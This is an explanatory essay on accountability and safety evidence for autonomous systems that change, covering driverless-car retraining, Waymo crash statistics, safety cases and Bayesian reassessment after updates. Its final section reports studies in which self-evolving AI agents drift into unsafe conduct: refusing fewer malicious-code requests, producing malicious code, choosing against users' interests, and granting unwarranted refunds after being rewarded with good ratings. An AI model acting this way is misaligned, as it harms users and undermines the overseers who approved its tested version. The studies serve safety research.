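# Accountability and explanation for autonomous systems that change their own behaviour

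## What it means for a machine to change its own behaviour

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Driverless taxis are a familiar example. A newer example is software agents, which are programs built around a language model that can run commands, use other programs and work through a long task alone. Some of these systems also change over time, so the machine that acts today may differ from the one its makers tested. When something goes wrong, people expect somebody to explain what happened and somebody to be held accountable. Changes in the system make both more difficult, to a degree that depends on what changed and who contributed to the change.

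A thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature. Its output varies all day, but it always follows the same rule, which an engineer chose and could write on a card. A modern driving system's rule can't be written so briefly. Its developer trained a neural network on a great many examples, which set the network's numerical values (the weights, or parameters), and then locked those values so that they don't change on the road. A coding agent may begin each session by reading a text file of instructions that it has permission to edit. If it adds the line "run the tests before saving" after a task goes badly, every later session starts from the new text. The agent will then act differently, although its weights are the same and no engineer chose the change.

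Only the coding agent among these machines modifies itself. A system modifies itself when it changes its own weights, memory, tools, instructions or code in a way that lastingly alters its behaviour. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar definition to robots. It requires that the change come from the machine's own experience, that it persist, and that the machine have some mechanism for starting it. A chatbot that picks up a user's preferences during a conversation and loses them when the conversation closes has adapted without modifying itself, because the change does not persist.

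### Degrees of change

Most machines in use fall somewhere between the thermostat and the self-editing agent. Robots mostly change little once deployed. Nguyen and colleagues report that developers usually train a control policy offline, freeze it and leave it in service for months or years. But joints wear, sensors drift and people rearrange rooms, so a frozen policy can perform worse over time. This is the main practical argument for letting machines change their behaviour while in use.

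In the mildest response, learning happens only at the developer's premises. Machines in the field send back records, and the developer trains a new version on them and sends it to the fleet as an update. Each version is still a locked system. Online learning goes further, because the system adjusts some of its own parameters while it works. A walking robot might retune its gait as a knee joint loosens, within bounds its developer set beforehand. Nguyen and colleagues find that methods for changing robots after deployment increasingly confine the change to small, reversible add-on modules and leave the main weights unchanged.

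Software agents mostly change their behaviour through text and code stored outside the model. The most extreme case would be a system that altered its own weights, for instance by generating training examples and running a training job on itself.

| Degree of change | Who proposes it | Who approves it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed and fixed | An engineer | The maker, sometimes a regulator | Anyone with the design |
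| Learned, then locked | The developer, through its choice of data and training | The developer, sometimes a regulator, before release | The developer can identify the version; nobody can simply read the behaviour off the weights |
| Updated by the developer from fleet data | The developer, often with software that picks out the problem cases | The developer, and a regulator where the law requires it | The developer in detail; others see a version number and whatever the developer discloses |
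| Learning online within limits | The system | A rule that people wrote in advance | The developer, if the machine reports its changes |
| Editing its own memory, tools or code | The system | A person, a test, or nobody, depending on the permissions | Anyone with access to the files who thinks to look |
| Changing its own weights | The system | Whoever controls the training run, which may be an automatic check | Those with access to the weights can see that numbers changed, but hardly what the change means |

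Self-modification begins at the fourth row. The rows are ordered by how far the change is from a human decision, not by how dangerous it is. A one-line edit that gives an agent access to a payment system could matter far more than a small shift in its weights. Changes further down the table are not always harder to read, either. An agent's edits to its own instructions are in plain language, so they are easier to read than a car maker's changes to a neural network, though often nobody has to read them before they take effect. One product can also occupy several rows at once, for example if its weights are locked but its memory is editable.

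### The parts of an agent and the step between versions

For software agents there is a more exact description. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, write the agent at time t as a state with four parts:

A(t) = (Θ, M, T, W)

Θ stands for the model's parameters and M for memory and context, such as saved notes and user preferences. T covers the tools and skills the agent can call. W is the workflow, meaning the procedures the agent follows and the routing of work between several agents. The paper notes that the parameters of deployed language models typically stay fixed, so most self-modification happens in M, T and W. A statement that "the model has not changed" can therefore be true even when the system's behaviour has changed.

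An agent changes from A(t) to A(t+1) in several stages. Suppose the coding agent's job is to repair a program. It takes in the goal and the relevant files, then acts, leaving a trace of what it did. It then receives feedback that the repair broke something else and that it saved its work without running the tests. A proposal mechanism uses the trace and the feedback to produce candidate updates, such as a new line in the instructions or a small tool that runs the tests automatically. A selection policy picks one of these updates or no change, based on how useful it estimates each would be and whether the agent has the authority to make it. Finally, an update operator commits the selected change, revises it, ignores it or quarantines it. If the change is committed, the changed agent, A(t+1), starts the next task.

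An update gate is a test or approval that a proposed change must pass before it takes lasting effect. Separating the stages shows that the gate belongs between selection and commitment. Chen and colleagues insist that showing a change is useful does not replace permission to make it, since an edit that helped with one task may carry assumptions that fail in the next. Many real agents do not separate the stages this clearly. If an agent can freely edit its own instruction file, a single model output can propose, select and commit a change, with no gate in between unless someone has added one.

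The boundaries between the four parts are also unclear. In this scheme, ordinary files belong to the outside environment, while memory belongs to the agent. A project note on a disk is part of the environment when the agent only looks something up in it. If the agent's software loads the same note at the start of every session and treats it as instructions, the note has become part of the agent for the purposes of its conduct. Chen and colleagues handle this by distinguishing permission to store an item from what they call activation authority, which is permission for a stored item to influence a later decision. For example, an agent may be allowed to keep a stranger's email but not to follow instructions in it.

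### Driverless cars are retrained, not self-rewriting

Some machine-learning systems continue to learn while in use, and others do not. People who know that driverless cars depend on machine learning often suppose that each car learns as it drives and gradually changes its behaviour. The same idea appears in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) by the International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental think tank linked to the OECD. The report warns that a vehicle's code "may substantially re-write itself later" and so invalidate its certificate, and it describes machine-learning systems as continuing to learn in use.

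Waymo, the best-documented operator, runs driverless taxis in American cities. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two learning loops, both of which end before a new version of the driving software reaches the road. In the inner loop, the software drives in a simulator and earns rewards and penalties for its actions. The outer loop starts from real trips. A grading program flags poor driving in the fleet's records, the company generates better alternatives as training data, and the retrained software goes back through the simulator. Waymo releases the new version only after its safety process finds no unreasonable risk. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the same sequence of extracting data, labelling it, retraining, validating and then applying the safety framework.

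At Waymo, people approve changes to the software. According to the company's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), safety-relevant updates must meet twelve acceptance criteria, and a steering committee and a Safety Board oversee the decision. The criteria also feed into Waymo's safety case, its structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. In one episode that Waymo (2023) recounted, very heavy fog in San Francisco's Balboa Terrace neighbourhood caused its cars a temporary problem. The company then tested a newer software version, released shortly after the event, in the same scenario and confirmed that it could drive through fog that thick.

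These are one company's accounts of itself, but the regulatory record makes it more likely that the pattern is general. Many countries settle their vehicle rules together at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Its working party on automated vehicles discussed *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), a paper from CLEPA and OICA, the associations of parts suppliers and car makers. The French expert welcomed the principle that developers validate software and then freeze it, and an expert from the International Telecommunication Union advised the group to consider a general ban on online learning in cars. The motoring federation FIA (2021) had already said that self-learning functions should not be allowed in operation. In the session on FIA's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the car makers' expert agreed with the federation about online learning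 and supported the view that a new version of approval-relevant AI software needs its own approval.

UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommended that AI updates not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. This is only guidance, so it doesn't show what every car does. Still, a car that rewrote its own driving software on the road would go against its own industry's stated position. The United Nations rules for automated driving that UN News (2026) reported in June also require manufacturers to run audited safety management throughout the system's life.

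Publicity keeps the confusion going. After a demonstration ride with the London start-up Wayve, Tech Brew (2025) repeated the company's description of its model as letting vehicles "learn in real time". A later test-ride report by Driving Vision News (2026) says the computer in the boot of a Wayve car logs data for offline training. Both reports can be accurate if "learn" in the first means only that the car responds to a changing scene, which a locked system also does.

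Map updates are harder to classify. Waymo compares its detailed maps to a memory and reports that an AI-driven system updates them continuously. A car might therefore take a junction differently from one day to the next because its map changed, even though its driving software did not. Whether that counts as self-modification depends on what one includes in the system. If the system is a single car, the change comes from outside, as a new software version does. A system defined as the fleet together with the company's servers, labelling programs and grading programs includes a good deal of software that proposes changes to other software. The narrower definition is better for questions of accountability, because the wider one obscures the people who decide what to release by treating them as part of the machine.

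The Transport Forum's worry is still valid but needs restating. A retrained version may differ from the certified one as much as a self-rewritten version would, and the Forum suggests recertification when hardware or software changes pass some threshold. The practical difference is that someone at a known company approved the retrained version on a known date.

### Autonomy and learning

Much of the confusion about cars comes from conflating autonomy with learning, which vary independently. Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without human direction. A system has learned if data or experience, rather than explicit programming, shaped its behaviour, and it may have finished learning before anyone uses it. The OECD's definition of an AI system, which ITF reproduces, lists autonomy and "adaptiveness after deployment" as separate properties that vary by degree.

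*Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (Chesterman, 2019) contrasts cruise control, which automates the car's speed under a driver's supervision, with a vehicle that makes decisions without driver input. The industry's scale of driving automation, from level zero to level five, measures only this autonomy, by how much of the driving remains with the human. A robotaxi with locked software ranks high on the scale but learns nothing on the road. A phone keyboard that picks up its owner's slang learns every day but has almost no autonomy, since the owner chooses each word.

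### Accountability and its neighbours

Accountability is a relation in which someone must explain and justify conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, stresses that the term means little unless we specify who owes the account, to whom, for what and by which standard. He borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron between forensic accountability, which concerns who should answer for a past harm, and agent accountability, which a person owes to whoever delegated a task to them. A firm can satisfy one and fail the other, for example by giving its client a full log of everything its software agent changed but giving nothing to a stranger whom the agent defamed.

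A person is morally responsible for conduct when it belongs to them in a way that makes praise or blame fitting. Lechterman sets out a prominent view that nobody can be accountable for something without being responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote an early study of accountability and computers, holds that responsibility is enough to justify demanding an account from someone, but is not necessary. Her view fits ordinary practice better, since the owner of a dog that snaps a sound lead and bites someone has to answer for the bite even if the owner is blameless. If she is right, a person injured by a machine may still have someone to question when there is a responsibility gap, meaning that no person can fairly bear moral responsibility for what the machine did. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders go further and argue that an artificial agent can itself be accountable, because people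 can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. That seems to stretch the word "accountable", because a program can be deleted without having justified its conduct to anyone.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and it may exist without moral blame. Someone can also meet it without explaining how the harm happened. For example, a taxi operator might pay a cyclist's hospital bill under a law that does not require proof of fault, and never tell her how the car came to hit her.

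Transparency means that information is available. A developer could publish every edit an agent made to its own instructions and still be unaccountable if no outsider had the standing to demand a reason for any of them. Transparency also differs from explanation, which states why something happened in terms that the person asking can follow. A rejected loan applicant may download the weights of an openly released model, but she will not learn from them what counted against her.

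The first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car shows the difference between explanation and accountability. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Chesterman recounts from the crash investigators' preliminary report that the software classed her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. With 1.3 seconds left, it determined that the car needed emergency braking, a function that was switched off to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior". These facts explain much of why the car did not brake. Accountability concerns whether switching the function off was defensible, and who had to defend it to Herzberg's family or to a court.

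## Proving safety when behaviour is designed and when it is learned

To defend switching off emergency braking, Uber would have needed to argue that the test car was safe enough without it. Engineers normally make such an argument before release in a document called a safety case, which gives supporting evidence and limits the argument to a stated use in a stated environment. The method is easiest to follow for a machine whose behaviour somebody designed.

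### From hazard to test

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on drones that inspect underground mines, where satellite positioning does not work. If a drone loses its signal, it has to retrace its path and land by itself. The project team listed the hazards, which included flying too close to a surface, hitting equipment and, at worst, causing a fire or an explosion, and derived safety requirements from them. The team also checked whether one fault could disable several protections at once, and tested the drone in a laboratory and in a simulated mine.

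Suppose a drone is required to stay at least a metre from any surface. A designer fits a distance sensor and writes a line of code that stops the drone when the reading falls below one metre. A tester then flies it at a wall. Anyone who doubts the result can trace the test back to the line of code, the requirement and the hazard behind it. As long as the sensor works, a few tests around the one-metre mark can cover the untested readings too, because the code treats a reading of 40 centimetres exactly as it treats 90.

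Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for catching space debris, for which engineers wrote 20 requirements in a restricted form of English that software can check. Some requirements that seemed to be met in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

In aviation, much of the confidence in software comes from the way people build and check it. The standard DO-178C sets 71 assurance objectives for the most critical software. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes an account of how such work bears on reliability: more assurance gives assessors more reason to believe that the program has no dangerous faults at all. A program without such faults cannot fail dangerously, so

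P(failure) = P(failure, if the program has faults) × P(the program has faults)

If assessors are 99% confident that a program is fault-free, and a faulty one would fail once in a thousand flights, the chance of failure is one in 100,000 per flight. Supporting the same figure with evidence from flights alone would take hundreds of thousands of flights without a failure.

### Where learning weakens the chain

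The drone may also have a camera and a neural network that has to recognise people. Nobody can write out what a person looks like from every angle and in every light, so developers collect labelled pictures instead. These pictures replace part of the requirement. If hardly any of them show people lying down, that part of the requirement is missing, and probably no document records the omission.

When behaviour is learned, inspectors also cannot trace a requirement to the code that meets it. They could read every weight in the network without finding the rule for recognising a person, because no single line or number contains it.

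Tests also prove less when behaviour is learned. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that puts the probability of a pedestrian in part of a video frame at 83%. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign. The tester of the distance sensor could infer from one result what would happen at nearby readings, but that inference fails with this network, so the tests cover little more than the situations that somebody sampled.

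More tests of the same sort may not help. In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) warn that accuracy on a test set can inspire too much confidence, because relying on it means assuming that most future data will resemble the data already collected. They also describe how a programmer can misread what a system has learned. A program that seems to have learned to reach a goal square may only have learned to reach a green square, and it will pass every test in which the goal is green.

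Engineers often respond by relying less on the learned component. Burton and colleagues list the usual measures for cars: several independent ways of sensing the same object, plausibility checks, operation only in well-mapped districts, and a rule that the car stops at the roadside when the situation is unclear. These make it easier to argue that the learned component is safe, but they add cost or reduce what the car can do. Other developers avoid learning where they can. Farrell and colleagues describe DAISY, a hospital triage assistant that applies rules specified by clinicians so that doctors can examine how it reached a suggestion. They call this a compromise because rule-based methods are often easier to verify, but learned ones typically scale better.

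### The gap between intention and specification

Burton and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what designers intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. They give three causes: the environment is too complex to describe in full and keeps changing, the system itself is complex and hard to predict, and people are handing over decisions that used to depend on human judgement. For instance, traffic law may forbid crossing a solid line, yet a human driver will cross one to get round an obstacle, and the drivers behind expect it. The designer of a self-driving car has to specify when the car may do the same.

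Machine learning suits tasks that nobody can specify, but according to Burton and colleagues, it moves the difficulty from specifying the behaviour to demonstrating that the learned behaviour matches what the designers intended. The designers also have a less complete specification to compare that behaviour with.

Their medical example, AI Clinician, shows how awkward that can be. The program recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It uses 48 variables to sort each patient into one of 750 states, and it ignores the patient's history. It also uses only what staff have entered in the electronic record, so it might recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much already. The most direct test would be to follow its advice and compare the outcomes with ordinary treatment, but bad advice could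 kill people. The developers instead used past records to estimate how its recommendations would have turned out. To do so, they had to model doctors as if they, too, considered only the patient's present state.

*Mind the Gaps* argues more broadly that the same three causes also open gaps in responsibility and liability. On a view that goes back to Aristotle, people deserve blame only for what they had some control over and could have understood. If a car does not behave as its maker intended, because the maker could not fully specify what it intended, the maker's control is weak. If nobody could foresee the car's decision or make sense of it afterwards, the maker's knowledge is weak too. The liability gap is the risk that the injured person bears the loss. Under English law, an employer must usually pay for an employee's negligence at work. A robot cannot be negligent in law, so a firm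 that replaces staff with robots may escape that duty, and the victim must instead prove fault or a product defect.

The semantic gap is less closely linked to liability than to responsibility. Even a fully specified robot can't be negligent in law, so the liability gap would exist without a semantic gap. Poor specification widens it, because a victim will struggle to prove a defect when nobody wrote down what the system should have done. On responsibility, Burton and colleagues accept that negligent ignorance is no excuse. A company that knows where its specification is thin and releases the car anyway can be asked to defend that decision.

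They propose settling more of these questions during design. Engineers, lawyers and people with experience of the setting would judge borderline cases, such as the solid line, and compare their judgements with general principles, revising either until the two agree. The philosopher John Rawls called this method reflective equilibrium. The safety case would then record the remaining gaps and how responsibility is divided between maker, operator and user. The authors concede that this does not deal with harms caused by events after the design phase. It also cannot cover situations that the participants did not think of.

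### How many miles would be enough

If people cannot inspect a learned system's rules, they can still watch it work for a long time and count its failures. Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a fatal crash in every mile, and that the miles are independent. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that remains plausible after a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

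(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A million miles without a failure therefore rule out only rates worse than about three per million. A car with a worse rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a record. This is not the same as a 95% probability that the true rate lies below the bound.

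*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, roughly 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about four centuries with the same fleet. The report concluded that test driving alone could not show before release that the cars' death rate was low enough. A few million miles might be enough for injuries and ordinary crashes, which are much more common.

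Ten years later, Waymo has nearly covered the first of those distances. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, and it now drives millions more each week. This mileage alone doesn't show that Waymo has almost passed the RAND test, because the formula requires a record without deaths. Waymo does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. It also drove these miles while running a taxi service, whereas the RAND report was about proving safety before release.

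The evidence on more common events is much stronger. The company's rate of crashes involving a serious injury or death is 0.01 per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about three crashes, where average drivers would have had about 58. A count this small is uncertain, but its 95% upper bound is about 7.75 crashes, or 0.03 per million miles, which is a seventh of the human rate. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less frequent.

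Waymo made this comparison itself, and it acknowledges that the human and driverless data do not match perfectly. Police never hear of many human crashes, for example, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upwards. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides an outside check. IIHS researchers selected the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 that described crashes an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin the rate was 4% higher, though on a small sample. Both analyses found that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, though their percentages should not agree exactly because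 they use different periods and definitions.

### What an update does to the evidence

The 3/n formula assumes one car with one failure rate, but Waymo's total pools all its software releases. On a strict view, most of those miles are not evidence about the version now on the road. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only if it used the same version of the software that the claim is about. Under this rule, every release resets the count to zero, and a company that updates its cars every few months may never collect enough miles on one version to support any claim about deaths.

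Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, find that current practice often either keeps all the old evidence after a change or discards it. Keeping it all is too lenient for a retrained network, while an update that corrects a spelling mistake on the passenger's screen doesn't seem to justify discarding it.

In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts by stating how likely each possible failure rate is, then revises those estimates as evidence comes in. Few assessors can justify such a detailed starting point, and the result depends heavily on it when few or no failures have been observed. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that can be defended, then calculates with the most pessimistic starting point that fits them.

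*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the amount of road testing needed depends on developers' confidence beforehand. If they start out 90% confident that their car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human. If they start out only 10% confident, they need 476 million. The higher starting confidence might come from backing up the learned parts with a simple emergency system that developers can verify.

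If the company replaces the software after those 69 million miles, how many more miles it needs depends on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles the old version needed starting from zero, because the assessor had a strong belief in the old version's design. For the new version, the assessor believes only that it is probably no worse than the old one, which leaves a one-in-five chance that it is worse. The old version's miles can't remove that doubt, because the old version may have been excellent and the new one mediocre. Past a certain point, more miles from the old version increase the number needed from the new one, since they make it more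 likely that the old version was exceptional. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a "too good to be true" case.

In the 2026 paper's more modest example, the software stays the same while the season changes from winter to summer. If assessors are 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises other recent work that adds prior confidence that the software has no faults. That work finds that driving before a change can strengthen a safety claim when few miles have been driven since.

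Miles driven by earlier versions can count as evidence, but only under several assumptions, including that each version has a constant failure rate and that its miles are independent. Miles driven by identical cars in the same fog bank are not independent, because the cars share the same weaknesses. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), assuming independence can make an assessment very optimistic as failure-free tests accumulate.

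The most fragile assumption is the level of confidence that the update did no harm. Lowering it from 99% to 80% adds about 150 million miles, but it cannot be measured directly. An assessor has to estimate it from simulation, tests of the new version and perhaps the results of earlier updates. For a retrained network, simulation and testing have the same weaknesses that led people to rely on road miles. "No worse" also refers to the overall crash rate, so a new version could have fewer crashes in total and still be worse at noticing cyclists at night. In robotics, Nguyen and colleagues found that existing self-updating systems do not explicitly enforce a rule against losing safety-critical abilities.

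Companies rarely wait for all this evidence before they release cars. They put a few on the road, use the miles driven without incident to justify a few more, and repeat. The public carries some of the risk while the fleet grows. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports Bishop and colleagues' argument that this "confidence bootstrapping" is inevitable, and describes their method for limiting the risk.

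Waymo's pooled record is weak evidence about any particular release, and the company concedes that splitting the miles by release would reduce statistical power. The record is much better evidence about how the company makes and approves releases, since the versions that passed have been safe on the whole. Waymo says the results build confidence in its process. That inference holds only while the process stays roughly the same and every change goes through it.

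### What standards ask of learned components

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires a safety case, but Burton and colleagues point out that it covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a road sign may be working as built, with no broken part or programming error. A companion approach, Safety of the Intended Functionality, addresses such shortcomings, but in 2019 it still focused on driver assistance rather than highly automated driving.

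Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that two other standards encourage the use of operating evidence, UL 4600 for autonomous products and IEC 61508 for safety-related electronics in general. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 also allow "proven in use" arguments. None of these standards specifies how much weight the belief that a changed system is no worse should carry once new evidence arrives, and the table above depends on that weight.

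For cars, the clearest exclusion of online learning is still the position that FIA and the car makers took at UNECE. UNECE's own guidance is less strict. There is a good statistical reason for the exclusion: a car that kept adjusting its own driving would never stay the same version long enough to build up a record, and nobody would have assessed whether each adjustment made it worse.

The same reasoning applies to aircraft. Meeting the 71 objectives of DO-178C gives assessors grounds for confidence in a particular program. If that program kept learning in flight, it would no longer be the program they had assessed, and those grounds would not cover the changes.

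### Whether fixed systems are easier to assure

A system can be fixed without anybody having designed its behaviour, as Waymo's locked networks are. The claim, often made, that fixed systems are easier to assure than learning ones therefore combines two properties: being fixed and being designed.

Designed behaviour is easier to inspect, but that helps only if the inspector asks the right question. The first Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, reused guidance software from Ariane 4. The new rocket built up horizontal speed faster, so a number grew too large for the space the program allowed, and the rocket broke up less than a minute into its flight. The software did not learn, and any reviewer could have read every line, but the engineers relied on its good record on Ariane 4, which did not apply to the new rocket's faster flight. In the Tempe crash, too, people had chosen to switch off emergency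 braking, and someone could have reviewed that decision beforehand.

Waymo's record is the best evidence that a system can be safe when its core behaviour is learned. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, over a distance long enough to rule out luck. Learned behaviour may still be harder to assure than designed behaviour, because the strongest part of this evidence took more than 200 million miles on public roads to collect, after the company had already decided that the cars were safe enough.

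The record also covers only one company. The federal reports that IIHS examined included 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise and 10 involving cars from Zoox, two other driverless-car companies. Neither published its mileage, so outsiders can't tell whether those numbers are good or bad.

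## What happens to safety when agents change themselves

Waymo can collect evidence about its cars because each version of the software stays the same until the company replaces it. A software agent that edits its own instructions may be a different system by the end of the week, one that perhaps nobody has tested. Since 2025, researchers have been measuring how these changes affect safety, mostly by testing the same agent before and after it changes itself.

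### What counts as drift

Drift is the gradual movement of an agent's behaviour away from what people tested or intended, through changes that may each look harmless. For example, a customer-service agent might keep notes on which replies earned good ratings. One note records that a refund pleased a customer, and later notes record the same. After a few hundred conversations, the agent offers refunds to people who never asked for them, although every note was accurate.

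An attack differs from drift because somebody outside the system is trying to make it misbehave. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that drift produces no detectable anomaly at any single step. An ordinary bug is in the software from the start, so an agent that miscalculates refunds does so on its first day. The environment can also change while the system stays the same, for example when the shop adopts a new refund policy and nobody tells the agent.

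One way to tell these apart is to restore the version that people approved and give it the same case. If the old version also fails, the cause is a bug or a change in the environment. If it succeeds, the agent's later changes caused the failure. Investigators also need to know where each change came from, because an attacker may have planted one. Drift can also make attacks easier. In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a real personal agent, OpenClaw, became less resistant to outside manipulation after learning from ordinary user approval, though only slightly in some settings. Contrasting examples largely restored its resistance.

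### The misevolution study

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for cases where an agent's changes to itself lead to unintended and possibly harmful results. Their study, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, covers the same four parts of an agent as the A(t) notation: model, memory, tools and workflow. The table gives the main before-and-after results, and the last column shows the effect of the remedies they tried.

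| Part changed | Agent | Measure | Before | After | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | SEAgent, which operates a computer | Unsafe actions completed | 39.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Memory | SE-Agent, which repairs software | Requests for malicious code refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | SE-Agent | Malicious code produced | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory | Several models using AgentNet's memory | Choices against the interests of users or others | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
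| Workflow | Coding agent tuned by AFlow | Requests for malicious code refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Coding agent tuned by AFlow | Malicious code produced | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

SEAgent, which is a different system from SE-Agent, trains its own model on practice tasks that it builds around its recent failures. Before this training it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, and afterwards it did neither reliably. Its overall score on RiOSWorld, a set of safety tests for agents that use a computer, rose from 39.5% to 55.3%, where higher is worse. Results worsened in eight of the ten risk categories, stayed at zero for social media, and improved from 44.4% to 12.5% for reCAPTCHA, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Jiang (2026) reports in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* that SEAgent is the only agent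 working through a screen that has been shown to suffer such a loss of safety.

The study also tested Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems, solves them and trains on the results. All the models gave fewer safe answers after this training, even though the training material contained nothing explicitly harmful. The researchers repeated the training for 200 steps, measured safety every ten steps and found that it declined gradually. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before Absolute-Zero training.

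SE-Agent worked through three rounds of software repairs and wrote down strategies that had helped, but its model did not change. With access to those notes, it refused barely half of the requests for malicious code, down from nearly all. In about a quarter of its responses, it neither refused nor produced working malicious code.

For the AgentNet test, the researchers wrote 40 histories in which some action had repeatedly earned good feedback, then added a case where that action was wrong. One medical agent told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths, because reassurance had worked before. Without the memories, no model made an unsafe choice. The test shows how models act on a misleading memory, but because people wrote the histories, it gives little evidence of how often agents would build up such a memory themselves. A simulation of 100 customer conversations came closer to testing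 this. The agent remained safe for the first 50 or so, then suddenly got much worse by round 60, though the size of the change is uncertain because each check used only ten test questions. According to its logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

Shao and colleagues tested tool reuse by giving agents 25 pairs of tasks. An agent could write a tool for a harmless first task and reuse it in a second one where security mattered. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong, either because the tool was insecure or because the agent applied it carelessly. The study gives no failure rate from before the agents made tools, so a locked agent writing fresh code each time might have done just as badly. The researchers also offered agents 371 software projects containing hidden malicious code. Even the best model rejected only 7.28% of them, though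 telling it to check each project for safety raised that to 69.0%. A locked agent that accepted outside code would have the same weakness, so this result isn't evidence of drift.

AFlow is a program that searches for the procedure that solves the most coding problems. After 20 rounds, it chose a procedure that makes three independent attempts and picks the best. When a request was harmful, the picking step could select the most detailed answer, which was sometimes the most dangerous. The remedies for memory and workflow were also only added instructions, such as telling the agent to treat memories as references rather than rules. They helped, but none restored an agent's original level of safety.

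### Harmless experience and later harm

SE-Agent became less safe after doing ordinary repair work. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined this effect in seven models whose weights stayed fixed. The agents completed harmless tasks on websites or in simulated homes, saved what they had learned, and then faced harmful requests. The share of harmful requests carried out rose for every model on all three sets of tests, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points.

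Extra text in a model's input can make it behave worse whatever the text is about, so the researchers replaced the saved experience with ordinary instructions of the same length. On one set of web tests, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests at the start, 51% with its saved experience and 38% with the ordinary instructions. The content of the experience therefore seems to matter. Most of it described how to get things done, with very little about when to stop.

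Part of the increase has a less troubling explanation. In the household tests, 18% to 39% of the failures the researchers examined occurred because experience had fixed formatting mistakes that previously kept the agent from completing the harmful task. Saving examples of refusals reduced the harm but also made agents refuse harmless requests. No agent returned to its original level of safety simply by continuing to work.

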